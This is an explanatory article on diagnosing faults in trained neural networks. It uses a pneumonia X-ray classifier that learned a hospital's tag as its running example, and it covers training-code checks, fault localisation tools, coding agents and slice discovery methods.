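# Diagnosing and debugging errors in gradient-trained neural networks

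## What counts as a fault in a trained neural network?

Debugging a neural network means detecting wrong outputs, finding their cause and correcting it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. Because nobody wrote the network's rules by hand, a programmer cannot simply trace a wrong output to the line of code that produced it. The cause may lie in the training code, the examples, the parameters, or the way somebody later uses the network.

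### Learning from labelled examples

This work usually deals with supervised learning, in which a developer collects inputs x₁, …, xₙ and labels each xᵢ with the correct answer yᵢ. For a network that screens chest X-rays, the input is a grid of pixel values, and the label is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The network f, with parameters θ, maps an image x to a number p = f_θ(x) between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability of pneumonia.

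A loss function measures how far p is from the label. The common choice, cross-entropy, charges −log p for a patient with pneumonia and −log(1 − p) for one without, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of this average, one per parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and repeats the step many thousands of times, usually computing the gradient from a small batch of examples each time. The developer chooses the step size η, called the learning rate.

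A network with millions of parameters can lower its loss by memorising the training examples, so developers hold some data back. They use one part (the tuning or validation set) to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep another, the test set, for a final estimate of performance on new data. That estimate is reliable only if the new data resemble the test set.

The network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list produced by a late layer is called the input's embedding. Inputs that the network treats similarly tend to have embeddings that are close together, so several diagnostic methods work on embeddings instead of pixels.

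### A network that reads the hospital's tag

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on held-out patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

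Of the X-rays from the two training hospitals, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. One strong clue was a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image.

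Gradient descent would pick this up because knowing only a patient's hospital lowers the loss. By the study's counts, a network that gave every patient the pooled pneumonia rate, about 10%, would have an average cross-entropy of 0.33, while one that gave each patient their hospital's rate would have 0.22. The network can therefore remove a third of the loss without using any information about the lungs, and the gradient has no term that distinguishes medical reasons for a lower loss from administrative ones.

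Suppose a simplified version of this network is trained on X-rays from two hospitals. One sees a lot of pneumonia and stamps a tag in the corner of its X-rays, while the other sees little and stamps nothing, so the network learns to raise its score when the tag is present. The tag is a spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks of this sort by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group. To confirm that a network depended on the tag, they added it to untagged images that the network had not assigned to that age group and measured the fraction that switched to that group. They called a network spurious if the fraction exceeded 0.85 and normal if it stayed below 0.1.

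In real cases, the signal can appear in many parts of an image. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so removing the token would not have hidden the source. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other documented signals, including surgical skin markings in photographs of skin lesions and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner.

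### Why a wrong output has no address

Suppose the tag-reading classifier gives a healthy patient a high score. If a person had written the rule, the program would contain a line that raises the score when the tag is present, and a debugger could stop at that line. The actual program defines the layers, a loss and an update loop, and all of that code may be correct. The dependence on the tag exists only in the combined values of the parameters. The network that Zech and colleagues used has 6,963,081 parameters, and every batch of training images could change all of them.

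Inspecting a network can reveal a suspicious component without showing whether it caused the error. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an image network built from attention heads, units that weigh parts of the picture against each other. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head focused on the corner containing text annotations at the expense of the lungs. When they switched off this head and two other suspect heads in a diagnostic classifier, the prediction changed for 9.8% of the images that showed this pattern and 11.7% of those that did not. They conclude that the network stores the signal redundantly, in more heads than they found. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the diagnoses had never depended on the text. They had also first found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, before it had any training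 on X-rays.

### Error, systematic error, fault

Engineers do not agree on what "fault", "error" and "failure" mean. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, in which a failure is a departure from correct service, an error is the wrong system state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard that partly reverses this order, since an error can be a human action and a fault is how that error appears in the software. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "error" for the wrong output.

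A single error is one wrong output on one input, and it can occur without a fault. A diagnosis of pneumonia also depends on the patient's history and symptoms, so a network that receives only the X-ray will get some patients wrong however well its developers do their work. A systematic error is a raised error rate across a group that one can describe, such as pneumonia patients whose X-rays carry no tag. It gives reason to suspect a fault but does not identify which one, since either bad labels or too few examples from the hospital that doesn't tag its X-rays could cause it.

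A fault is a defect in code, data, trained parameters or use whose correction removes errors. A claimed fault can therefore be tested by correcting it. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) applied a test of this kind to a published benchmark of 58 faulty networks, mostly from programmers' forums. It excluded cases that did not match their original source, that nobody could reproduce, or whose published repair brought no statistically significant improvement. Nine cases remained, and seven of them combined two or more types of fault, so even a confirmed fault may involve defects in several places.

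A stricter definition, which *TopoMap* (2025) attributes to a team led by Nargiz Humbatova, requires a human mistake during development or training. The tag does not clearly meet this definition, since the technicians placed it correctly, the labels may all be right, and any mistake was in pooling data from two hospitals with such different patients. Judging that the signal is spurious also takes medical knowledge. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.

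A fault can also be dormant, Avižienis's term for a fault that is not currently causing an error. The pooled network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, roughly what networks trained at a single hospital achieved there. Its advantage on the pooled test set probably came mostly from telling the hospitals apart, so a developer who looked only at the pooled AUC of 0.931 would have mistaken the fault for a good result.

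### Detection, localisation, repair

*A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes testing as only the first step of debugging, followed by locating the fault and fixing it. The pneumonia network's drop in performance in Indiana showed that something was wrong, but not what. Locating the fault required manual review of the X-rays, which is how Zech and colleagues discovered that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text.

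One of their experiments comes close to showing what repair would involve. They drew training sets of equal size that differed only in the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the pooled test data and 0.641 in Indiana. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. The gain in Indiana is uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the confidence intervals overlap. The loss on the pooled test data is much clearer, so a developer who judged the repair by the usual test score would have undone it.

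### Where faults lie

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, proposed in 2020 to sort faults by the point at which they enter the process. They write supervised learning as two lines:

learning: arg min_θ L(X_train, Y_train; θ)

prediction: y_test = f_θ(x_test)

A defect in the training data (X_train or Y_train) is data contamination, a defect in the parameters θ is model contamination, and a defect in the test input x_test is test-time contamination. The scheme is tidy and, as intended, easy to turn into experiments. It has no separate category for faults in the training code, which it covers only through the damage they do to θ.

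The other main classification mostly covers faults in code. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) derived it from 1,059 forum threads, bug reports and code changes, and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. It groups 375 instances of 92 types of fault under five headings: model, tensors and inputs (tensors are the arrays of numbers that pass between layers), training, use of graphics processors, and misuse of the programming library.

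| Place | Adebayo and colleagues | Humbatova and colleagues | Example in an X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | No class of its own | All five headings | A wrongly calculated loss |
| Training data | Data contamination | Training, under data quality | Wrong labels; the hospital's tag |
| Trained model | Model contamination | No type for parameters changed after training | Top layer reset to random values |
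| Use | Test-time contamination | No heading of its own | Inverted images from a new scanner |

Many faults in code stop the program, and these are easier to deal with than silent faults, which raise no error message. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about loading images with the colour channels in the wrong position: "that actually was a silent bug and it was running".

Faults in the data rarely stop training. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of the same study, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) checked the program on 122 reports. It missed 7 of the 41 that were positive for pneumonia and wrongly marked 7 of the other 81 as positive. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*,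 Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in a large public collection of chest images. Of the 21 developers who answered a survey by Humbatova and colleagues, 95% had met faults in training data, and 78% of those said that finding and fixing them took high effort. Nobody said the same of tensors with the wrong shape. Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews but only once in the forum threads and code repositories, which suggests that counts of public bug reports badly understate how common they are.

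The trained model itself can be damaged, for instance when a bug resets some weights to their random starting values. It is unclear how common such damage is in practice, since Humbatova and colleagues found no real fault in their collection that matched it. A related fault is freezing a layer by accident, so that training leaves it unchanged. The network still trains, but less well. Freezing is often deliberate, as when Pedersen and colleagues froze a whole image network and trained 17 small classifiers on its internal layers.

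In use, a sound network can receive inputs that were prepared differently from the training images or that come from a different population. Where a fault lies can depend on when such inputs first appeared. The inverted X-rays were a possible spurious signal because they were in Mount Sinai's training data, but they would have been a preprocessing mismatch if they had first arrived after training. The tag is also ambiguous, since one could blame the pooled data or the decision to use the network at a third hospital. In practice, the answer depends on which of the two somebody can change.

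An engineer who receives the tag-reading classifier without knowing about the tag would learn little from checking the training code, because the code is correct. Slicing the data would help her find describable groups of patients with high error rates, such as pneumonia patients whose X-rays lack the tag. A unit test would check whether the score stays the same when she pastes the tag onto an X-ray or paints it out. An influence estimate would identify which training images would most change a particular wrong score if given slightly less weight, and she could then check whether they carry the tag. A saliency map would estimate how much each pixel mattered to that score, so she could see whether the corner mattered more than the lungs.

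## How can you tell whether the training code is broken?

Even with the tag-reading classifier, an engineer who does not yet know where the fault lies should check the training code first, since many checks take only seconds and a fault there can distort everything she measures later. She can't compare the program's output with a known correct answer, because anyone who knew the right parameters would have no need to train. Instead, she checks for properties that a correctly written training program should have, whatever it learns.

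### Checks on a single batch

Several of these checks began as advice on blogs. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) credits posts by Chase Roberts, Andrej Karpathy and Tilman Krokotsch, and combines their advice with some newer ideas in a library of 18 checks that run on one batch before training begins.

The simplest check is to measure the loss before the first update. An untrained classifier has not yet learned to favor any class, so it should give each of C classes a probability near 1/C. Its cross-entropy should then be near −ln(1/C) = ln C, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 for two. A much lower value suggests that the labels are leaking into the inputs or that the loss is wrong. A much higher value means that the network's initial predictions are confident and mostly wrong. Gwardys found that, with ten classes, the EfficientNet and MNASNet image networks in the widely used torchvision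 library start at two to six times ln C. Networks can usually recover from a bad start during training, so torchtest2 only gives a warning.

A gradient check compares the slope that the program calculates with one measured directly. Suppose a classifier has a single parameter θ, takes one number x and outputs p = σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For a patient with pneumonia the loss is −ln p, and calculus gives its slope as (p − 1)x. With x = 2 and θ = 0.5, p is 0.7311 and the slope is −0.2689 × 2 = −0.5379. To measure the slope without calculus, compute the loss a little to either side:

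loss at θ = 0.51: 0.307922

loss at θ = 0.49: 0.318680

measured slope: (0.307922 − 0.318680) / 0.02 = −0.5379

Suppose a programmer wrote the gradient by hand and left out the factor x. The program would use −0.2689, half the true slope. The sign is still right, so training still lowers the loss, but more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.299, whereas the correct gradient would have lowered it to 0.285. A falling loss curve would not reveal the bug, but the gradient check shows a 50% disagreement. When Gwardys wrote a small program with a missing factor of this kind, torchtest2 was the only tool in the comparison to catch it.

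The two points should be close enough that the loss curve barely bends between them, but far enough apart that rounding doesn't erase the difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.5 and 0.5 + 10⁻⁸ are the same number, so the measured slope would be zero. The check also needs two loss calculations per parameter, or nearly 14 million for the network that Zech and colleagues used, so it is practical only for a small copy of a network or a sample of its parameters. Modern libraries derive gradients automatically, so the check is most useful for gradients written by hand.

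Every parameter that is meant to train should receive a gradient and change after one update. If a parameter receives no gradient, the program has probably left its layer out of the calculation or cut the chain of derivatives leading back to it. If it receives a gradient but doesn't change, the problem is probably in the optimiser, which applies the updates. This happens when a developer replaces the last layer of a network after creating the optimiser, which then keeps updating the old layer. A gradient of exactly zero is weaker evidence of a bug, because designers often start a layer at zero on purpose, which gives the layers that feed into it zero gradients on the first step.

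If a check for zero gradients uses the sum of the outputs as its loss, every classifier that outputs probabilities will fail it. The gradients will all be zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. When the user supplies no loss, torchtest2 avoids this by giving each output a random weight before adding them.

After training, a network's output for one image should not depend on the other images in the batch. To test this, torchtest2 replaces the first image with a copy of the second and checks whether the outputs for the others change. This test exposed a bug in GCViT, an image network in the popular timm library. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives every window a vector computed from the whole image. For two images, A and B, with two windows each, the windows are ordered A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the vectors in the order A, B, A, B, so some windows received a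 vector from the wrong image. The network's raw scores, which had an average magnitude of 0.21, changed by up to 0.01 depending on the rest of the batch. Replacing one function call removed this dependence, which loss and accuracy curves could not have shown.

The best-known check is to train repeatedly on one batch. A network with thousands of parameters should be able to memorise a handful of images, even with wrong labels, so if the loss does not fall, something is preventing the network from learning. The threshold for passing matters, because some faults still let the loss fall partway. In many libraries, the cross-entropy function takes raw scores and converts them to probabilities itself, and a common mistake is to convert them beforehand as well. The function then receives numbers between 0 and 1, and with ten classes even a perfect classifier cannot get a loss below −ln(e/(e + 9))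 = 1.46. The initial loss is still about 2.30, so checking it does not reveal the fault. The fall from 2.30 to 1.46 is about 37%, which passes a rule that requires the loss to fall *by* 10% but not one that requires it to fall *to* 10% of its initial value. On a real program with this fault, the lenient rule gave no warning, but torchtest2, which applies the strict rule by default, did.

### Planting faults to test the checks

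To measure how much these checks catch, Gwardys planted faults in models, which software engineers call mutation analysis. The study applied 17 types of silent fault to 103 healthy models, mostly from three public libraries. Gwardys had fixed false alarms that torchtest2 raised on those models, so the tool was partly tuned to them. For a fairer test, Gwardys stopped changing the tool and tested it on 191 models from families that were new to it, with 2,561 planted faults.

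Because a tool that raises an alarm on everything would catch every planted fault, Gwardys also ran each tool on the unmodified model, and counted a detection only if the tool failed the faulty version and passed the healthy one. A training monitor, which checks 100 training steps for symptoms such as infinite gradients or a loss that does not fall, raised an alarm for 61% of the planted faults in the held-out models, but also for 24 of the 191 healthy models. Its score under this rule was 48%. Under the same rule, torchtest2 detected 78% of the faults (95% confidence interval 75 to 80), an older library, torchtest, detected 40%, and overfitting one batch detected 22%. As a further control, Gwardys planted a change that has no effect, and torchtest2 flagged none of the 190 models that received it.

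| Planted fault (held-out models) | torchtest2 | Training monitor | Overfitting one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer defined but never used | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| Optimiser lacks the last layer | 94% | 87% | 2% |
| Learning rate of zero | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| Supposedly frozen layer still trains | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention mask ignored | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Samples mixed within the batch | 61% | 2% | 0% |
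| Starting weights ten times too large | 16% | 29% | 0% |
| Dropout still active after training | 0% | 2% | 0% |

An attention mask tells a network which positions in its input are padding, and dropout switches off random units during training. Most faults in either leave the network able to memorise a batch, so testing whether it can overfit one batch is almost no help in detecting them. The zero for torchtest2 on dropout slightly understates what the tool detected, because it counts only outright failures and the tool gave a new warning in 70% of those cases.

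Fourteen healthy held-out models failed torchtest2 in at least one of three runs. Gwardys checked the failures by hand and judged eight to be true findings, five to be false alarms and one to be caused by the shrunken test configuration. Three of the true findings came from models in the Hugging Face library that ignore their attention mask, so padding changes their predictions.

Gwardys measured the 78% on fault types that the checks were designed to catch, so it does not estimate the share of everyday faults that the tool would find. Gwardys also wrote the tool and the planted faults, and set the monitor's thresholds. The checks cover a much smaller share of the real faults in two outside collections. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow, 13 crashed the program, 6 were questions with no fault behind them, and 9 were silent faults. A check on a model and one batch could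 catch only three of those nine, and only three of 18 silent training errors that another team had published. torchtest2 flagged all three from Stack Overflow and both of the published errors that Gwardys could port. The silent faults that such a check could not catch were in places such as the training loop, the data loading, the compiler or the communication between processors. The checks are still worth running because they take a median of one second, but passing them leaves most of the program unexamined.

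### Watching the training run

Finding those other faults requires observing the program while it trains. Monitors usually check losses, gradients and activations (the outputs of a network's internal units) against fixed rules. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) introduced TheDeepChecker, which checks such properties before, during and after training.

*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) tested how well faults can be detected from training curves. The study planted 27 kinds of fault in 59 small programs from Stack Overflow, kept only faults that measurably changed test accuracy, and logged 30 values per pass through the data for 14,227 runs. A classifier trained on these curves then tried to identify the faulty runs of programs it had not seen. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty runs that are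 flagged), was 0.825. Calling every run faulty would score 0.818, because 69% of the runs were faulty. On a measure that gives 0 for calling every run faulty and 1 for a perfect classifier, the classifier scored 0.227. Jahan did not tune the classifiers, and better ones may score higher. But some kinds of fault, such as those in the optimiser, barely altered the typical loss curve even though they changed accuracy.

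The loss curve can also look normal when a very large run has a serious fault. While engineers were training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, weights that should have stayed identical on different GPUs (the processors that do the training) drifted apart, but the loss looked fine. The engineers took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it, according to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

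A simple check that the copies are equal would have caught this early. A condition like this, which must hold throughout a run, is called an invariant. Writing invariants by hand for every program is laborious, so Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that infers them. It records function calls and variable values in programs known to work, such as tutorials, finds relations that hold in them, and checks whether those relations also hold in a new run. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within a single training step. It also found six previously unknown faults in popular libraries. However, it needs working examples similar to the program being tested, and someone writing a new kind of network may not have any.

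### Comparing a run with a trusted one

If a simpler version of the training program exists, a developer can run both and compare their intermediate values. This suits large models, which train on many GPUs at once, each holding part of the model or the data, because the code that splits up the work is easy to get wrong. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares one training step of the distributed program with the same step on a single GPU, using a small version of the model and the same starting parameters and data. It records each layer's inputs and outputs, reassembles the pieces from different GPUs, and computes the relative difference ‖A − B‖/‖A‖ for each matching pair.

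The two runs never match exactly, because computers round and the order of additions affects the result. In three-digit arithmetic, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if you add from the left, because each 0.4 is rounded away, and 101 if you add the small numbers first. To estimate how much difference rounding alone can cause, TTrace runs the trusted version twice, the second time with its input shifted by about one rounding error, and measures how much each layer's numbers change. For layers that do not amplify small disturbances much, TTrace proves that the expected difference in the outputs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The two faults plotted in the paper caused errors around 100 times the size of a rounding error, which left plenty of room for a threshold between rounding differences and those faults.

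A fault in an early layer causes mismatches in the layers after it, so a list of mismatches doesn't show where the fault is. TTrace therefore overwrites the input of every layer, in both versions, with the same numbers. This stops errors from spreading, so only the faulty layer still produces a mismatch. In one test case, Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, looked up the wrong word vectors when several GPUs shared the table. The loss curves took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%, while TTrace detected the fault in 54 seconds. It detected all 11 known faults that the team reproduced and found 3 new ones, all of which the framework's developers confirmed. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead verifies that a distributed training plan is equivalent to the model's logical specification.

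Comparing two versions cannot reveal a fault in something they both use, such as the compiler, which translates the developer's program into faster machine code. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, examined 296 high-priority bug reports from one year of PyTorch, the library in which many networks are written. In 57 of them, the compiler had produced wrong outputs without any error message. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the compiler faults in the paper's benchmark. Hardware can also be at fault. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs that pass general stress tests but silently miscalculate on particular training data. Replaying the exact computation that had gone wrong helped ByteDance deal with 40 such incidents.

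### Tools that name the fault

Fault localisers for training programs try to identify which setting or line to change. They mostly target small programs that run without crashing but learn badly. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues describe the main ones in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024). UMLAUT applies ten rules of thumb from textbooks, documentation and blogs, such as normalising the input data. NeuraLint checks the program's structure against 23 rules without training the model. DeepDiagnosis monitors a training run for symptoms such as vanishing gradients and suggests a change for each.

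Rules like these are easy to understand, but they can point to the wrong cause. *DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tiny network that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its accuracy was stuck at around 50% because of a bad learning rate, an unsuitable loss function and too little training. UMLAUT produced five messages, but only the one about the learning rate identified a real cause. Two of the others appear whenever the last layer does not use softmax, the usual function for turning several scores into probabilities.

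To build DeepFD, Cao and colleagues put common faults into hundreds of programs, tracked 20 quantities during training, and summarised each quantity with 8 statistics, giving 160 features per program. They then trained classifiers to predict the types of fault from these features. After a diagnosis, the tool searches the source code for the line that sets the suspected item. On the tiny network, it identified all three faults but also reported the activation functions, which were not among them. On a benchmark of 58 programs, it correctly diagnosed 52% and located the fault in 42%, compared with 27% and 23% for the best competing tool.

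An independent comparison, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, reported less favourable results. It tested the four tools on the nine real cases that it could confirm from that benchmark, plus 13 planted faults. DeepFD had the highest average recall, 0.31, where recall is the share of the fault types in the known fix that a tool identifies.

The scores were low partly because the tools were marked against a single known fix. A fault may have several fixes, so this can make a tool look worse than it is. If a network has learned too little, for example, a higher learning rate or a longer run may each fix it, and a tool that suggests either has given useful advice. The researchers searched for other fixes by changing one setting at a time, training each variant ten times and building on the most promising ones. They kept every version that did at least as well as the known fix. With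 48 hours per fault, they found an average of 69 alternatives for the planted faults and 28 for the real ones. In one real case, the known fix changed the optimiser and the learning rate, and the search found 73 others. When the alternatives also counted as correct, average recall rose to 0.61 for DeepFD, 0.39 for NeuraLint, 0.25 for UMLAUT and 0.20 for DeepDiagnosis.

The same study gave the program text to GPT-4 with a short prompt. Its average recall was 0.91 when alternative fixes counted and 0.84 when they did not, far ahead of the specialised tools. On the nine real faults, its recall was 0.79, against 0.50 for DeepFD. Its precision was only 0.46, so more than half of the fault types it named were not in the fix that best matched its answer. Every program in the benchmark was faulty, so the test could not measure how often GPT-4 reports faults in correct programs. The real cases also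 came from public forum posts that the model may have seen in training.

GPT-4 was also good at repair, though it may not have identified the faults. The researchers had planted seven faults in one news classifier, which cut its accuracy from 0.82 to between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the fault. GPT-4's version averaged 0.81 for each fault. Most likely, the model replaced the settings with ones that generally work for such a task. That is fine for a developer who only wants a working classifier, but it would not help her understand the failure.

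### Coding agents that run the checks

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it was given only the program text. A current coding agent can also run experiments. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released language models. An agent decides which checks to run and in what order, proposes causes for any failure, and reruns parts of the job with one setting changed. It cannot change the pass/fail rules. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer approves the plan and confirms each problem.

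Plumbline's checks extend the ideas behind the one-batch tests and TTrace. Before the program loads a released model, Plumbline fills every parameter with "not a number", so that any parameter the loading code skips is easy to spot. It tests the export code by training for one step with a learning rate of zero and checking that the exported model matches the original bit for bit. It also compares gradients with those of a trusted implementation, one layer group at a time. Because rounding differs between versions, a group fails only if its relative error exceeds four times the larger of two measured noise levels. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, the check also plants that fault in a copy of its input and passes only if it detects the fault.

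In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. By the time of the paper, developers had fixed or received reports of 42 of the problems, including 8 that the Amazon team raised first. This is good evidence that agents can find real faults in current training code when they have reliable checks to run. However, the count doesn't measure how many problems they missed, and the system relied heavily on the fixed checks, so it is hard to tell how well an agent would do without them.

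## How do you find the groups of inputs on which a model fails?

A model whose training code passes every check can still fail on a particular group of inputs, and its overall accuracy may give no hint of this. Suppose the developers of the tag-reading classifier test it on 10,000 X-rays:

| Group | Patients | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Pneumonia, tag visible | 800 | 40 | 5% |
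| Pneumonia, no tag | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 360 | 3.6% |

The classifier is right 96.4% of the time, yet it misses 70% of the pneumonia patients whose X-rays have no tag. Even a developer who checked the pneumonia patients separately would see that it finds 82% of them. The problem is obvious here only because the table already has a row for pneumonia patients without a tag. A subset of the data like this, whose members share a describable property, is called a slice, and slice discovery is the automated search for slices on which the model fails.

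### Hidden stratification

The best-known real case concerns collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), where a network can learn to detect the chest tube, or drain, used for treatment instead of the disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. When the team labelled the test images for drains, they found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. The overall figure mostly reflected the cases with a drain, which made up 80% of the total. Detection matters more in the cases without a drain, because patients with one are already being treated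 and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

A class can contain unlabelled subgroups, and a model can do much worse on some of them than on the rest of the class. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification. It can happen because of a spurious signal, but also because a subgroup is rare, has less accurate labels or shows subtler signs of disease. For example, one network detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

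Experts can list such subgroups in advance and label the test data accordingly, but they will miss any they didn't think of. They can also read through the errors, as the radiologist did, though it is easy to overlook a rare subgroup that way. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a less laborious method. They used k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters around k centres, to group the embeddings of the test images in one class, and then compared the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so someone who looked through both would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of limbs, the same procedure barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

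### Searching recorded attributes

The search is easier if the data come with attributes such as age and sex. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether 16 loan applicants will repay. It is right for 81% of applicants overall and for all the women, but for only half of the men aged 30 to 50. A slice is a group defined by fixing one or more attributes and leaving the rest open. Two sexes, three age bands and three ethnic groups give 47 possible slices (3 × 4 × 4, minus the case that leaves all three attributes open). The number of slices grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so a search program needs a way to rank slices and avoid examining most of them.

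Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which compares each slice S with the rest of the data, S′. It calculates an effect size:

φ = √2 × (average loss on S − average loss on S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

Here σ² is the variance of the individual losses, so φ measures the gap between the two groups' average losses relative to how much losses vary within each group. In one example, a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 has an average loss of 0.45 for people in professional occupations and 0.41 for men. Men still have the larger effect size, 0.28 against 0.18, because they are compared with women, whose average loss is 0.22, while people in professional occupations are compared with everyone else, whose average loss is about 0.33.

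A slice must also pass a significance test (Welch's t-test), which takes its size into account. A program that tests many slices will find some that pass by luck. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Slice Finder limits this with a sequential procedure called α-investing. The search starts with a budget for false alarms. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result adds some back. Slice Finder tests large slices first and uses much of the budget on them, assuming that most of the real problems will turn up early. Unlike many corrections for multiple testing, α-investing doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance.

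Slice Finder examines slices with one condition, then two, and so on. When a slice passes both tests, the program reports it and does not divide it further. This keeps the results short and readable. On the income data, the largest slice it found was married people, which covered nearly half the dataset and had an effect size of 0.58. But *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) points out that this rule can hide the worst slices. If "men" passes in the loan example, the program never examines "men aged 30 to 50".

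SliceLine instead gives every slice a single score and returns the highest-scoring ones:

score(S) = α(ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n / |S| − 1)

The first term rewards a slice whose average error ē_S is high compared with the average ē on the whole dataset. The second penalises a slice for being small compared with the n examples in total. The weight α sets the balance, and Sagadeeva and Boehm mostly use 0.95 in their experiments. Take the 200 untagged pneumonia patients above, and suppose that 100 of them are over 70 and that the classifier is wrong about 75 of those:

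no tag: 0.95 × (0.70/0.036 − 1) − 0.05 × (10,000/200 − 1) = 17.52 − 2.45 = 15.07

no tag, over 70: 0.95 × (0.75/0.036 − 1) − 0.05 × (10,000/100 − 1) = 18.84 − 4.95 = 13.89

The larger slice scores higher although its error rate is lower. With α = 0.99, the smaller slice scores higher, at 18.65 against 17.77. The choice of α therefore affects which problem a developer sees first. α must also be above 0.5, because at 0.5 the penalty always equals or exceeds the reward. For example, a slice with 2% of the data can have an error rate at most 50 times the average, which it reaches if it contains all of the errors, and at α = 0.5 the penalty would then cancel the reward.

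SliceLine avoids scoring every slice by using the fact that adding a condition can never increase a slice's size or total error. It also requires a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. In the X-ray example the minimum is 100 patients, so SliceLine can discard any smaller slice and every slice inside it. It can also discard a slice of any size that contains only 20 of the 360 errors. The best possible slice inside it would have 100 patients and all 20 errors, and would score 0.95 × (0.20/0.036 − 1) − 0.05 × 99, or about −0.6, which is below the whole dataset's score of zero.

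This pruning never removes a slice that belongs in the results, so the search is exact up to the largest number of conditions it tries. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows and 76 million attribute values, only 209 of those values covered enough rows to keep, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes.

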